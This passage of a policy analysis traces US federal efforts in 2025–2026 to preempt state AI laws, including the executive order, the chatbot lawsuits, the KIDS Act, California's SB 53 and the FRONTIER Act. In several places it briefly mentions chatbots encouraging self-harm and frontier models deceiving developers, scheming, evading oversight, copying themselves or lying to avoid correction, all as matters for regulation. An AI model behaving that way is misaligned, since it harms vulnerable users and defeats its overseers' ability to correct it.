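The defence bill went ahead without a ban, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and told the government to act until Congress passed a national standard. The table below lists the instructions and deadlines from the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

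| Agency | Instruction | Due | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | Formed it on 9 January; moved to join xAI's case against Colorado in April; filed a statement in xAI's case against Minnesota in August |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Had published no list by late June |
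| NTIA, part of Commerce | Make states with such laws ineligible for some leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Issued a notice on 3 September about gaps in coverage; senators were still asking for guidance on other uses later that month |
| FTC | Explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that alter an AI's truthful output | 11 March 2026 | Published a proposed statement on 1 July |
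| FCC | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones | 90 days after Commerce's list | Its chairman promised a proceeding |

*Mozilla* bears most directly on the FCC. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, had already said in September 2025 that the agency might block "heavy handed" state AI laws, and Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reported that experts were doubtful. Carr relied on a clause that overrides state laws preventing companies from offering a telecommunications service. But the FCC doesn't classify broadband as a telecommunications service, and AI models fit that category even less because they only run over broadband. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* traces the problem to the 2017 net neutrality repeal, when Republicans on the commission gave up authority over broadband in order to deregulate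 its providers. Their successors now need that authority to free AI companies from state laws.

The FCC's inquiry reunited part of the alliance from the *Mozilla* case. Free Press, EPIC and a group that opposes surveillance filed joint comments (EPIC, 2026). In a separate filing, state attorneys general argued that none of their AI laws was "remotely related" to entering or operating a telecommunications network, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. Carr later told senators that the agency would open the proceeding Trump had asked for and was "open-minded" about the result, according to FedScoop. But Trump's order ties the FCC's deadline to a list that the Commerce Department had not published.

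The FTC has a better starting point, because Congress did give it power over deceptive business practices. In its announcement, the agency says that a state law is void to the extent that it conflicts with a federal scheme, and gives Colorado's 2024 law as an example. The theory is that a company deceives its customers if it makes a model less accurate to satisfy a state's rules on discrimination. But if the company told customers about the change, it could obey the state without deceiving anyone, and the conflict would disappear.

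A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law but does not bind courts. In a joint filing against the proposal, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argued that the FTC cannot override state laws that Congress has left in place, and that letting officials decide which AI outputs are accurate enough would violate free speech. By the time the FTC published its proposal, Colorado had already replaced the law in question with a narrower one.

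Lawsuits do not depend on an agency's power to make rules, so the Justice Department could move faster. Trump had suggested arguing that state AI laws interfere with commerce between states. That argument is hard to win, because the Supreme Court has let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even when farmers raise them elsewhere. In Colorado, the department argued instead that the state's AI law denied people equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional discrimination but exempted efforts to increase diversity. Colorado repealed the law the next month, but businesses had been pressing for changes long before the federal case.

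The Minnesota case tests the limits Trump set for himself. The state's law bars websites and apps from letting users make AI nude images of real people, with penalties of up to $500,000. The Justice Department took no side on xAI's request to suspend the law, but it argued that Minnesota went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The White House had said that it would not target laws protecting consumers and children (Fortune, 2026), and many people would put Minnesota's ban in that category.

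Broadband money is the remaining lever, and the administration has used it first against net neutrality. About $21 billion of BEAD's funds remained in September 2026 (Neenan 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). The AI condition would apply only to money left over after states had paid for new connections, and Commerce had not explained how it would work. But in late 2025 NTIA had added a separate "Condition 50" to the main grants. A state that accepts the money must stop enforcing its broadband laws for 14 years against any provider that receives some of it. In California, most of the money would go to companies such as Comcast and AT&T (Dayen 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). The condition would free them from Wiener's law, something the Ninth Circuit refused to do.

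California took the $1.4 billion in BEAD funding in November 2026 and told the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, reports that the administration did not change its position. The Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to be clear when a state accepts them, so if California wins on vagueness, other states will have a way to resist a condition on AI.

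The threats may have partly worked even without a ruling. In the first half of 2026, 29 states enacted AI laws. Tech Policy Press (2026) suggests that federal pressure limited how many states acted but did not greatly reduce the number of laws. The effect of that pressure is hard to separate from that of ordinary lobbying.

### What the ban would have meant for laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two main state measures on the most advanced AI models, both became law in the six months after the Senate vote. Under the House text, neither state could have enforced its law until 2035. The exemption for criminal laws would not have covered them, because both rely on civil penalties.

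Under the Senate text, California and New York could have kept their laws by refusing the money. Cruz said only $500 million was at stake, which two rich states could easily have given up. Cantwell said they would have risked their whole broadband grants, in which case a governor might have had to weigh rural internet connections against rules for a few AI laboratories.

The Cruz-Blackburn version would have lasted until 2030. Its exemptions covered harms whose victims already had organised groups behind them, including harms to children and musicians. Nobody had asked for an exemption for laws meant to prevent a catastrophe, and the list did not include one. Trump's December order followed the same pattern. It directs his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, but gives laws on catastrophic risk no such protection. It also asks the FCC to consider a standard covering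 reporting and disclosure by AI developers, which make up most of what SB 53 requires.

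## Children's safety groups and the trade for preemption, 2024 to 2026

The children's groups that helped defeat the 2025 ban already had a stake in AI law. Families were suing chatbot companies, using lawyers and legal arguments from the campaign against social media. A year after the ban failed, the White House tried to win these groups over by offering them KOSA, the children's safety law they had wanted since 2022.

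### From social media lawsuits to chatbot lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of intense conversations with one of its chatbots. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders. Her lawyers came from the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which Matthew Bergman founded in 2021 to bring product liability claims against social media companies after spending much of his career suing over asbestos.

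In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who was 16 and had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months. The Tech Justice Law Project represented them alongside Jay Edelson, whose firm had helped win the Facebook settlement over facial scans. That November Bergman's firm and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI. Six concerned adults, so the lawyers had already moved beyond children's safety.

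Bergman's approach avoids Section 230 by suing companies over what they built instead of what their users posted. The main precedent is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Parents whose sons had died in a speeding car sued the maker of Snapchat, saying that a filter displaying a user's speed encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the claim concerned the filter's design, and any manufacturer has a duty to design products with reasonable care.

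### What the courts have said about chatbots

The first important ruling came in May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims against Character.AI. The company had argued that its chatbots' words were speech that users had a right to receive, and had not relied on Section 230 at that stage. It cited older cases in which judges had dismissed suits blaming songs and games for suicides. Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' free speech rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold so early in the case that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed the product liability claims to continue where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

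That distinction will be harder to apply to chatbots than to Snapchat's filter, which displayed a user's speed and expressed no opinion. A chatbot that deepens someone's despair does so in words, so a complaint about how it talks is close to a complaint about what it says. Conway is a trial judge, so her ruling does not bind other courts. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

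OpenAI's November 2025 answer in the Raine case denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, argued that he had broken its terms of use, and listed Section 230 among its defences. Two and a half years earlier, Altman had told Senator Graham he did not think OpenAI was claiming that protection. The defence looks weak because no other user wrote ChatGPT's replies to Adam.

### SB 243, GUARD and AI LEAD

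California legislators acted first, passing SB 243, a bill by Democratic state senator Steve Padilla that Garcia supported. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025. The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Businesses had kept fixed sums of this kind out of the 2022 federal privacy bill.

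The same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, sponsored by Common Sense Media, that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. He feared that it would amount to a ban. Three months later, Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children and AI. Some children's groups were bargaining with AI companies well before the White House made its offer.

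Hawley chaired a congressional hearing in September 2025 where Garcia and Matthew Raine testified. Within two weeks, he and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. The timing suggests that Hawley's product liability argument, which he repeated a year later about AI agents, came largely from the families' lawsuits.

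In October Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. It would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbot companies verify every user's age, and fine those whose chatbots encourage minors towards suicide or sexual conduct. GUARD would protect children from one kind of product, while AI LEAD would apply to any AI system and to victims of any age, so it could also cover other dangers.

### The offer

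In June 2026 Axios reported that the White House was negotiating with Marsha Blackburn to support her priorities in Congress in exchange for Congress overriding some state AI laws. Her office listed the Senate version of KOSA, age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people control over AI copies of their voice and appearance. Blackburn was a natural partner because she had ended the 2025 ban and no new one was likely to pass without her. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, she was also running for governor of Tennessee and wanted Trump's endorsement.

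The 2022 privacy bill also offered a trade for preemption, but a state that lost its privacy law would have gained a federal one. Under the 2026 offer, states might lose laws on AI and get a federal law on social media. How much they would lose depended on the wording. Blackburn's office said the package would displace only state laws on subjects it covered, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*.

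Mitchell (2026) reports in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* that White House staff presented a broader proposal to children's groups at a meeting. Of its five points, one concerned KOSA, two concerned state AI laws, and two concerned app stores and app developers. The points on state laws included overriding the state versions of the GUARD Act and all state protections for children on social media, such as parental consent rules. A White House official said that the meeting was preliminary and that the administration had no position on these proposals, so the groups were being asked to support a trade whose terms were not settled.

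Blackburn had already published her own much longer draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would have repealed Section 230 and required developers of the most capable models to manage catastrophic risks. The package her office described in June included neither provision. The White House had more reason to trade for KOSA, which the Senate had already passed once, than for the repeal of a law that most large internet companies depend on.

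### Why few of the groups were satisfied

Children's groups were uncomfortable with preemption, and White House officials disagreed among themselves about how far it should go, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, said a federal law should override state laws only on subjects where it provides protection. This test is sensible because it would let Congress replace state app store rules with a federal rule without also overriding state chatbot laws.

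Meta's change of position on KOSA made some advocates more suspicious. According to The Washington Times (2026), Meta had opposed the Senate's version, which Apple and X already supported. It dropped its opposition in mid-June. The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills* quotes Fight for the Future's explanation that the White House was packaging KOSA with two measures Meta had lobbied for, preemption and the App Store Accountability Act. The latter would move some responsibility for checking ages from Meta to Apple and Google. An advocate who had worked on KOSA told Mitchell that a version Meta could accept was probably not one she wanted. Or Meta may still have disliked KOSA but thought the package as a whole was worth it. Either way, Meta's current interests explain its position better than its long record of fighting such laws does.

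Some supporters of preemption also disliked the trade. Ash Johnson of ITIF wanted Congress to override state AI laws without attaching bills on children's safety or deepfakes, because she thought they were flawed and still unsettled. Maria Cantwell, who supported KOSA, also wanted to keep the subjects apart, saying "we don't need to tie it to bad AI policy", according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Johnson's plan was politically difficult because preemption on its own had failed in 2025, and Axios judged that no serious attempt could advance without protections for children.

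### The House's KIDS Act

On 29 June the House passed a different package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, by 267 to 117. That was 11 votes more than the two thirds of those voting required under the fast-track procedure it used. The Energy and Commerce Committee had approved the first version on a party-line vote in March. Its chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, then reached a deal on the version that passed with Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, who had worked on the 2022 privacy bill.

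The bill combines about a dozen measures on social media, games, pornography sites, children's data and chatbots. Chatbot companies would have to tell minors that they are talking to an AI and give them a crisis hotline number, according to *KIDS Act*, from Representative Cloud's office. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) also requires chatbots to advise minors to take a break after three hours of continuous use, the same interval as in California's SB 243.

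The KIDS Act differs from the White House offer in what it overrides. It displaces a state law "only to the extent" that the two conflict and lets states protect minors more strongly, an approach that the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) calls a "federal floor". A state could probably still give parents more control over a child's gaming account than the federal rules require. The bill also preserves state law on contracts, injuries and defective products, and leaves Section 230 unchanged. Politico's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026) notes that the bill does not preempt state AI laws, although Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*, thought the House might have expected White House support in return for backing preemption later.

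Most of the argument was over the duty of care. The Senate's KOSA would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, when they design features. The House version would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address a shorter list of harms, mainly violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs and alcohol. If a recommendation system kept showing diet videos to a girl with an eating disorder, a regulator could ask under the Senate bill whether a careful company would have built the system that way.

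On 10 February, 40 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate's KOSA and reject the House's, according to NAAG (2026), their national association. The attorneys general of Tennessee and Connecticut, the home states of Blackburn and Blumenthal, were among the four who led the letter. In May, New York's attorney general and 44 others warned that the KIDS Act could stop states from enforcing stronger laws. The June deal addressed much of that concern, but Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, still cited the concern as a reason for voting no.

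The trial lawyers' national association, AAJ (2026), argued in March that the earlier text would undercut state negligence law, because a negligence claim requires a legal duty. The final text protects state injury claims, and Pallone told the House that he intended existing suits against chatbot companies to continue. Cantwell and Blumenthal still feared that the bill could affect cases under way, according to IAPP's *US House passes the KIDS Act*. The bill does not bar such cases, but a company could argue to a jury that following the federal rules showed it had been careful.

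Civil liberties groups objected for nearly the opposite reason. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) quotes Joe Mullin of EFF, who argued that the bill would push companies to collect driving licences or face scans. The bill says its social media rules do not require age checks, but the rules apply whenever a company "should have known" a user was a minor, so a company that wants to avoid penalties has a reason to check everybody. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argued that the government may punish people who misuse a website but may not redesign the places where people speak. The trade association NetChoice also opposed the bill on free speech grounds.

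These groups had signed the 2023 letter defending Section 230 for AI, or resembled those that did. Their alliance again included companies and campaigners, who did not agree on every point. CDT opposed the incentive to check ages but called the preemption clause "appropriately narrow", according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026). The groups' constitutional argument is stronger against broad age checks than against checks on pornography sites, because the Supreme Court has upheld a Texas law requiring checks on those sites.

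Parents were divided too. Guthrie thanked two bereaved mothers who were watching the House debate and said that parents' voices had shaped the bill. Other groups led by bereaved parents had opposed the March version, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which had campaigned for FOSTA, held a briefing against the bill on the day it passed. One mother told Mitchell it was "devastating" that the White House had not consulted parents like her.

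### From the Senate committee to December

On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA, including its duty of care, by voice vote. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) describes the three other bills it approved. Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act would require parental consent for minors' accounts. Edward Markey's bill would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long companies keep memories of children's conversations. The third bill would order a study of AI toys. Committee leaders wanted a "clean" KOSA, so one senator withdrew an amendment about mental health advertisements.

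The committee therefore moved KOSA forward without the trade. Cruz said he would seek a vote in the full Senate and keep negotiating with the House. Civil rights groups complained that the bills offered people under 18 some privacy but set no rules on discrimination or transparency for anyone else.

Preemption then reappeared in a different bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were drafting a measure in September that would override state AI laws, put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The children's groups had spent four years trying to pass a duty of care for social media.

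Neither the KIDS Act nor the Senate's KOSA had become law by early December 2026. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The delay hurt children's groups that had refused the trade less than it hurt the companies, because state laws like SB 243 stayed in force. Eight state attorneys general had also sued OpenAI in October.

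### What the trade covered

The table lists what Blackburn's office and the White House put into the package in June, along with two additions that conservative groups asked for.

| Provision | What it would do | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Senate version of KOSA | Require reasonable care in designing platforms that minors use | Eating disorders, depression, exploitation, compulsive use |
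| NO FAKES Act | Give people control over AI copies of their voice and appearance | Impersonation and lost income |
| App Store Accountability Act | Make app stores check ages and obtain parents' consent | Minors using unsuitable apps |
| Preemption | Override some state AI laws | Companies' cost of following many laws |
| SCREEN Act (requested) | Make pornography sites verify ages | Minors seeing pornography |
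| GUARD Act (requested) | Ban companion chatbots for minors | Emotional dependence, self-harm, sexual content |

None of these provisions concerns dangerous capabilities or loss of control. None would make a developer protect its model from theft, report that an agent had escaped its test environment, or test whether the model can help design a pathogen. Age checks would not stop an adult from using a chatbot to plan an attack. The closest proposal in the wider debate was Hawley and Durbin's AI LEAD Act, which would let victims of a dangerous model sue, but neither side listed it.

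The preemption clause could still have affected laws on catastrophic risk. If it displaced only state laws on the package's own subjects, as Blackburn's office said it would, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would have survived. If the officials who wanted broad preemption had prevailed, those laws could have disappeared with no federal law to replace them. The children's groups had good reason to insist on a narrow clause because they had their own state laws to protect. Their success would also have helped AI safety groups, which had no provision of their own to bargain with.

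The chatbot cases come close to an alignment problem. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A model trained to direct suicidal users to help could stop doing so consistently after many messages. This is a small example of a system departing from its developer's intentions, and engineers could study it with some of the methods they would need for more dangerous failures. The legislation mostly focuses on the user instead, through hotline numbers, parental controls and reminders to take a break. A reminder after three hours may help a teenager, but it does not make the model's safeguards more reliable.

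## Bills on catastrophic risk and who backed them, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, three states passed laws on frontier models that addressed catastrophic risk, which the children's package did not cover. Members of Congress then argued over whether a federal law should add to those laws or replace them.

### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. After the veto, he asked a group of experts for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group recommended that companies disclose more, and Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 along those lines. It covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. The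 law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Reportable incidents include an alignment failure with no counterpart in the platform laws, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception is reportable only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

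The bill's sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, a group that works mainly on incomes and corporate power. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked him to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European rules.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors, Democrats Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, wanted to ban companies from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services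 will oversee the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 shortly before two members of Congress published a federal draft in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank the American Enterprise Institute, describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California and New York officials can punish a company that breaks its own safety plan, but the laws don't let them stop a release.

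### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill

In the week that Newsom signed SB 53, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and already handle secret work. Any developer above a computation threshold would have to submit its models for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day.

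The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes "scheming behaviour", which means an AI system deceiving the people who design or run it, for instance by hiding what it can do. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent rules, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The senators therefore proposed testing models first and letting Congress decide later what should happen to those that did badly.

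Both men came to AI safety from years of work on KOSA and Section 230, and met researchers who worried about catastrophe through the hearings they ran in 2023 and 2024. Their experience with social media probably explains why they wanted government tests instead of companies' promises. It does less to explain the clause on scheming, a term from alignment research. Mark Warner, another longtime critic of the platforms, also asked for mandatory testing in July 2026.

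### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an article in which the two said that such a policy would last only if "written by both parties". Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and ran a video game company. In 2022 Trahan introduced a bill that would have made the largest platforms assess their risks and pay for outside audits, much as the EU's Digital Services Act does.

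Most of the 269-page draft dealt with other subjects, such as job training and research. Its section on frontier models resembled SB 53, with the same thresholds for computation and revenue and the same 15 days to report an incident. The draft would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation, as SB 53 does. But it added outside checks, which SB 53 does not require. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would check each large developer's safety plan and whether the developer was following it.

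The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have required developers to plan for the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk of it "circumventing an oversight mechanism". This goes beyond anything resembling platform regulation, because an AI system might copy itself or sabotage research before any customer sees it, whereas a social network's dangers begin when the public uses it.

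The auditors would assess whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the draft defined as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster would still pass, because the expected loss is $50 billion. The draft gave no official the power to stop a model that failed.

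In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected this to displace the three states' frontier laws, along with a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules instead.

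Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Groups concerned about catastrophic risk also opposed it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's state, called it a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its focus on loss of control but would not give up the states' powers in exchange. The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the problem, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

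### The letter of 18 June

Two weeks later, Demand Progress, which had grown during the campaigns against SOPA and for net neutrality, organised a letter from more than 130 groups asking Congress to reject the draft. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) describes the letter as part of a campaign that began in response to earlier attempts to block state laws. The list of signatories in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* shows how many had taken part in earlier fights.

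Demand Progress, Fight for the Future and Free Press, three of the four main net neutrality groups, signed the letter. Of the three, only Demand Progress had signed the June 2025 letter against the ten-year ban. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, Common Sense Media and Access Now signed both letters, and several groups founded by bereaved parents also signed the new one. None of the fourteen organisations that defended Section 230 in December 2023 signed it, so the letter again came mostly from the platforms' critics.

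Unions were the largest new group. The Service Employees International Union and the American Federation of Teachers had taken little part in the internet fights, and the Communications Workers of America had been on the other side, opposing common-carrier rules for the telephone companies that employ many of its members. All three now had their own reasons to protect state law, since states also regulate how employers use AI.

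The signatories called the draft's training funds and transparency requirements worthwhile, and they described federal rules on audits and enforcement by state attorneys general as "legitimate proposals". But they argued that Congress could pass these measures without overriding state law, and that the draft would not force any company to "actually make its product safe".

The signatories mainly argued that regulating an AI model's development can't be separated from regulating its use. If a state forbids chatbots to help users build biological weapons, companies have to train their models to refuse, and could then argue in court that the state was regulating development. The signatories pointed out that critics had already made a similar complaint about the California companion chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed, saying it would force companies to change how they trained their models.

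The signatories were right about the biological weapons example, which concerns the gravest danger in the letter. They went too far when they said that almost any rule on an AI system's behaviour might disappear. The draft preserved general laws, injury claims and rules on use, so state requirements that self-driving cars obey traffic laws would probably have survived. Their stronger point was that a state attorney general with a small budget might drop a good case if it meant years of litigation over what "development" means.

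Encode and the Future of Life Institute, which had signed the 2025 letter, did not sign this one. Neither did Americans for Responsible Innovation, though it opposed the draft separately. More importantly, Congress was now offering AI safety groups a federal law, and the White House was offering one to children's groups that same month. In 2025 the ban had included nothing for either, which made it easy for them to work together.

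### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft, removed its sections on workers and research, and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam joined them. The bill is H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

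The new bill sorts developers into three groups by size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Developers with $1 billion of AI spending and $50 million of revenue over three years must also publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. Those with $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue must have a licensed organisation judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Because the bill counts spending, it covers well-funded laboratories that sell very little, which the June draft would have missed.

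| | California's SB 53 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | None | Government tests before release | Licensed organisations check safety plans and compliance | Yearly outside audit; licensed organisations also report on the largest developers at least every six months |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Energy Department studies the risk of incidents and reports to Congress | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
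| Power to stop a model | None | No release without taking part in testing | None | Commerce Secretary can suspend development, release or internal use |
| Internal use | Regular summaries of risk to the state | Duties tied to release | Safety plan must cover it | Quarterly summaries of risk; licensed organisations and emergency orders cover it |
| Models that deceive their developers | Company must report it if it happens outside a test and raises catastrophic risk | "Scheming behaviour" counts as an adverse incident | Safety plan must cover models that get around oversight | Same reporting rule as SB 53 |
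| Other governments' laws | Overrides city and county rules on the same subject | Leaves state law in place | Overrides state laws on model development for three years | Overrides state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes its clause on deception almost word for word from SB 53, the state law it would displace. The clause does not count deception in tests designed to provoke it, where researchers have found much of their evidence of models deceiving people. A company might therefore learn that its model lies to avoid correction and have no duty to report that as an incident, although its risk assessments might have to mention it.

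The 72-hour deadline matches GDPR's deadline for reporting a data breach to regulators. It may not come from GDPR, because New York's financial regulator has used the same deadline for cyberattacks since 2017, and New York's RAISE Act uses it too. All these rules rest on the idea that an early, incomplete report is more useful than a full one weeks later.

The power to stop a model is the biggest change from June. If the Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, he can issue an order that takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The company can ask for a hearing in the department, which must rule within 30 days. Apart from constitutional challenges, a court can review the order only after the Secretary makes it final, so a company could lose more than a month of sales before a judge considered whether he was right. A final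 order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so deliberately could go to prison.

The FRONTIER Act also makes this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Six weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to cut off Anthropic's best models. Under the bill, the department could still have done so for another reason, such as espionage, but not because it feared a catastrophe.

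Auditors would get limited immunity. If a model they had assessed caused a disaster, victims could sue them only for deaths or serious injuries and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The likely reason is that nobody would accept the work if a single mistake meant bankruptcy. Congress made a similar choice in 1996, when it limited websites' liability so that they would not be discouraged from screening posts. Unlike websites, auditors would need a licence, which the Commerce Department could revoke for poor work. The developers would get no immunity.

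The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If researchers found ways to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to lower the thresholds to cover them, whereas the European Commission can designate such models under the AI Act. Small developers would benefit from knowing that the department could not lower the thresholds, but the rule assumes that more expensive models will continue to be more dangerous.

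### Who supported the revised bill

*What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, collects praise for the FRONTIER Act from people who mostly had no part in the platform fights. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, thought it meaningfully better than the June draft. Trahan's office chose the quotations, but several of these supporters also had reservations.

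The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits, asked the sponsors not to override state laws until the federal replacements were ready. The preemption clause would instead apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish their first safety plans. For some months, a company might be free of the duty in SB 53 but not yet subject to its federal replacement.

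Some conservatives also supported it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, liked the choice to license auditors instead of writing technical standards into law, because auditors can update their methods as models change. His case for flexibility resembles the warning about an army of bureaucrats that Chris Cox gave in 1995 when he argued against having a federal regulator, but King accepts a federal official who licenses the auditors.

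The narrower preemption probably helped. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act as targeting laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The bill's text expressly protects state laws on children, consumer protection and civil rights, which most signatories of the June letter had wanted to defend. But the June draft would have returned power to the states after three years, while the FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date. That gave more reason for worry to anyone who feared, as Carson did, that the first major law on a technology often becomes the last.

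### The case for one national rule

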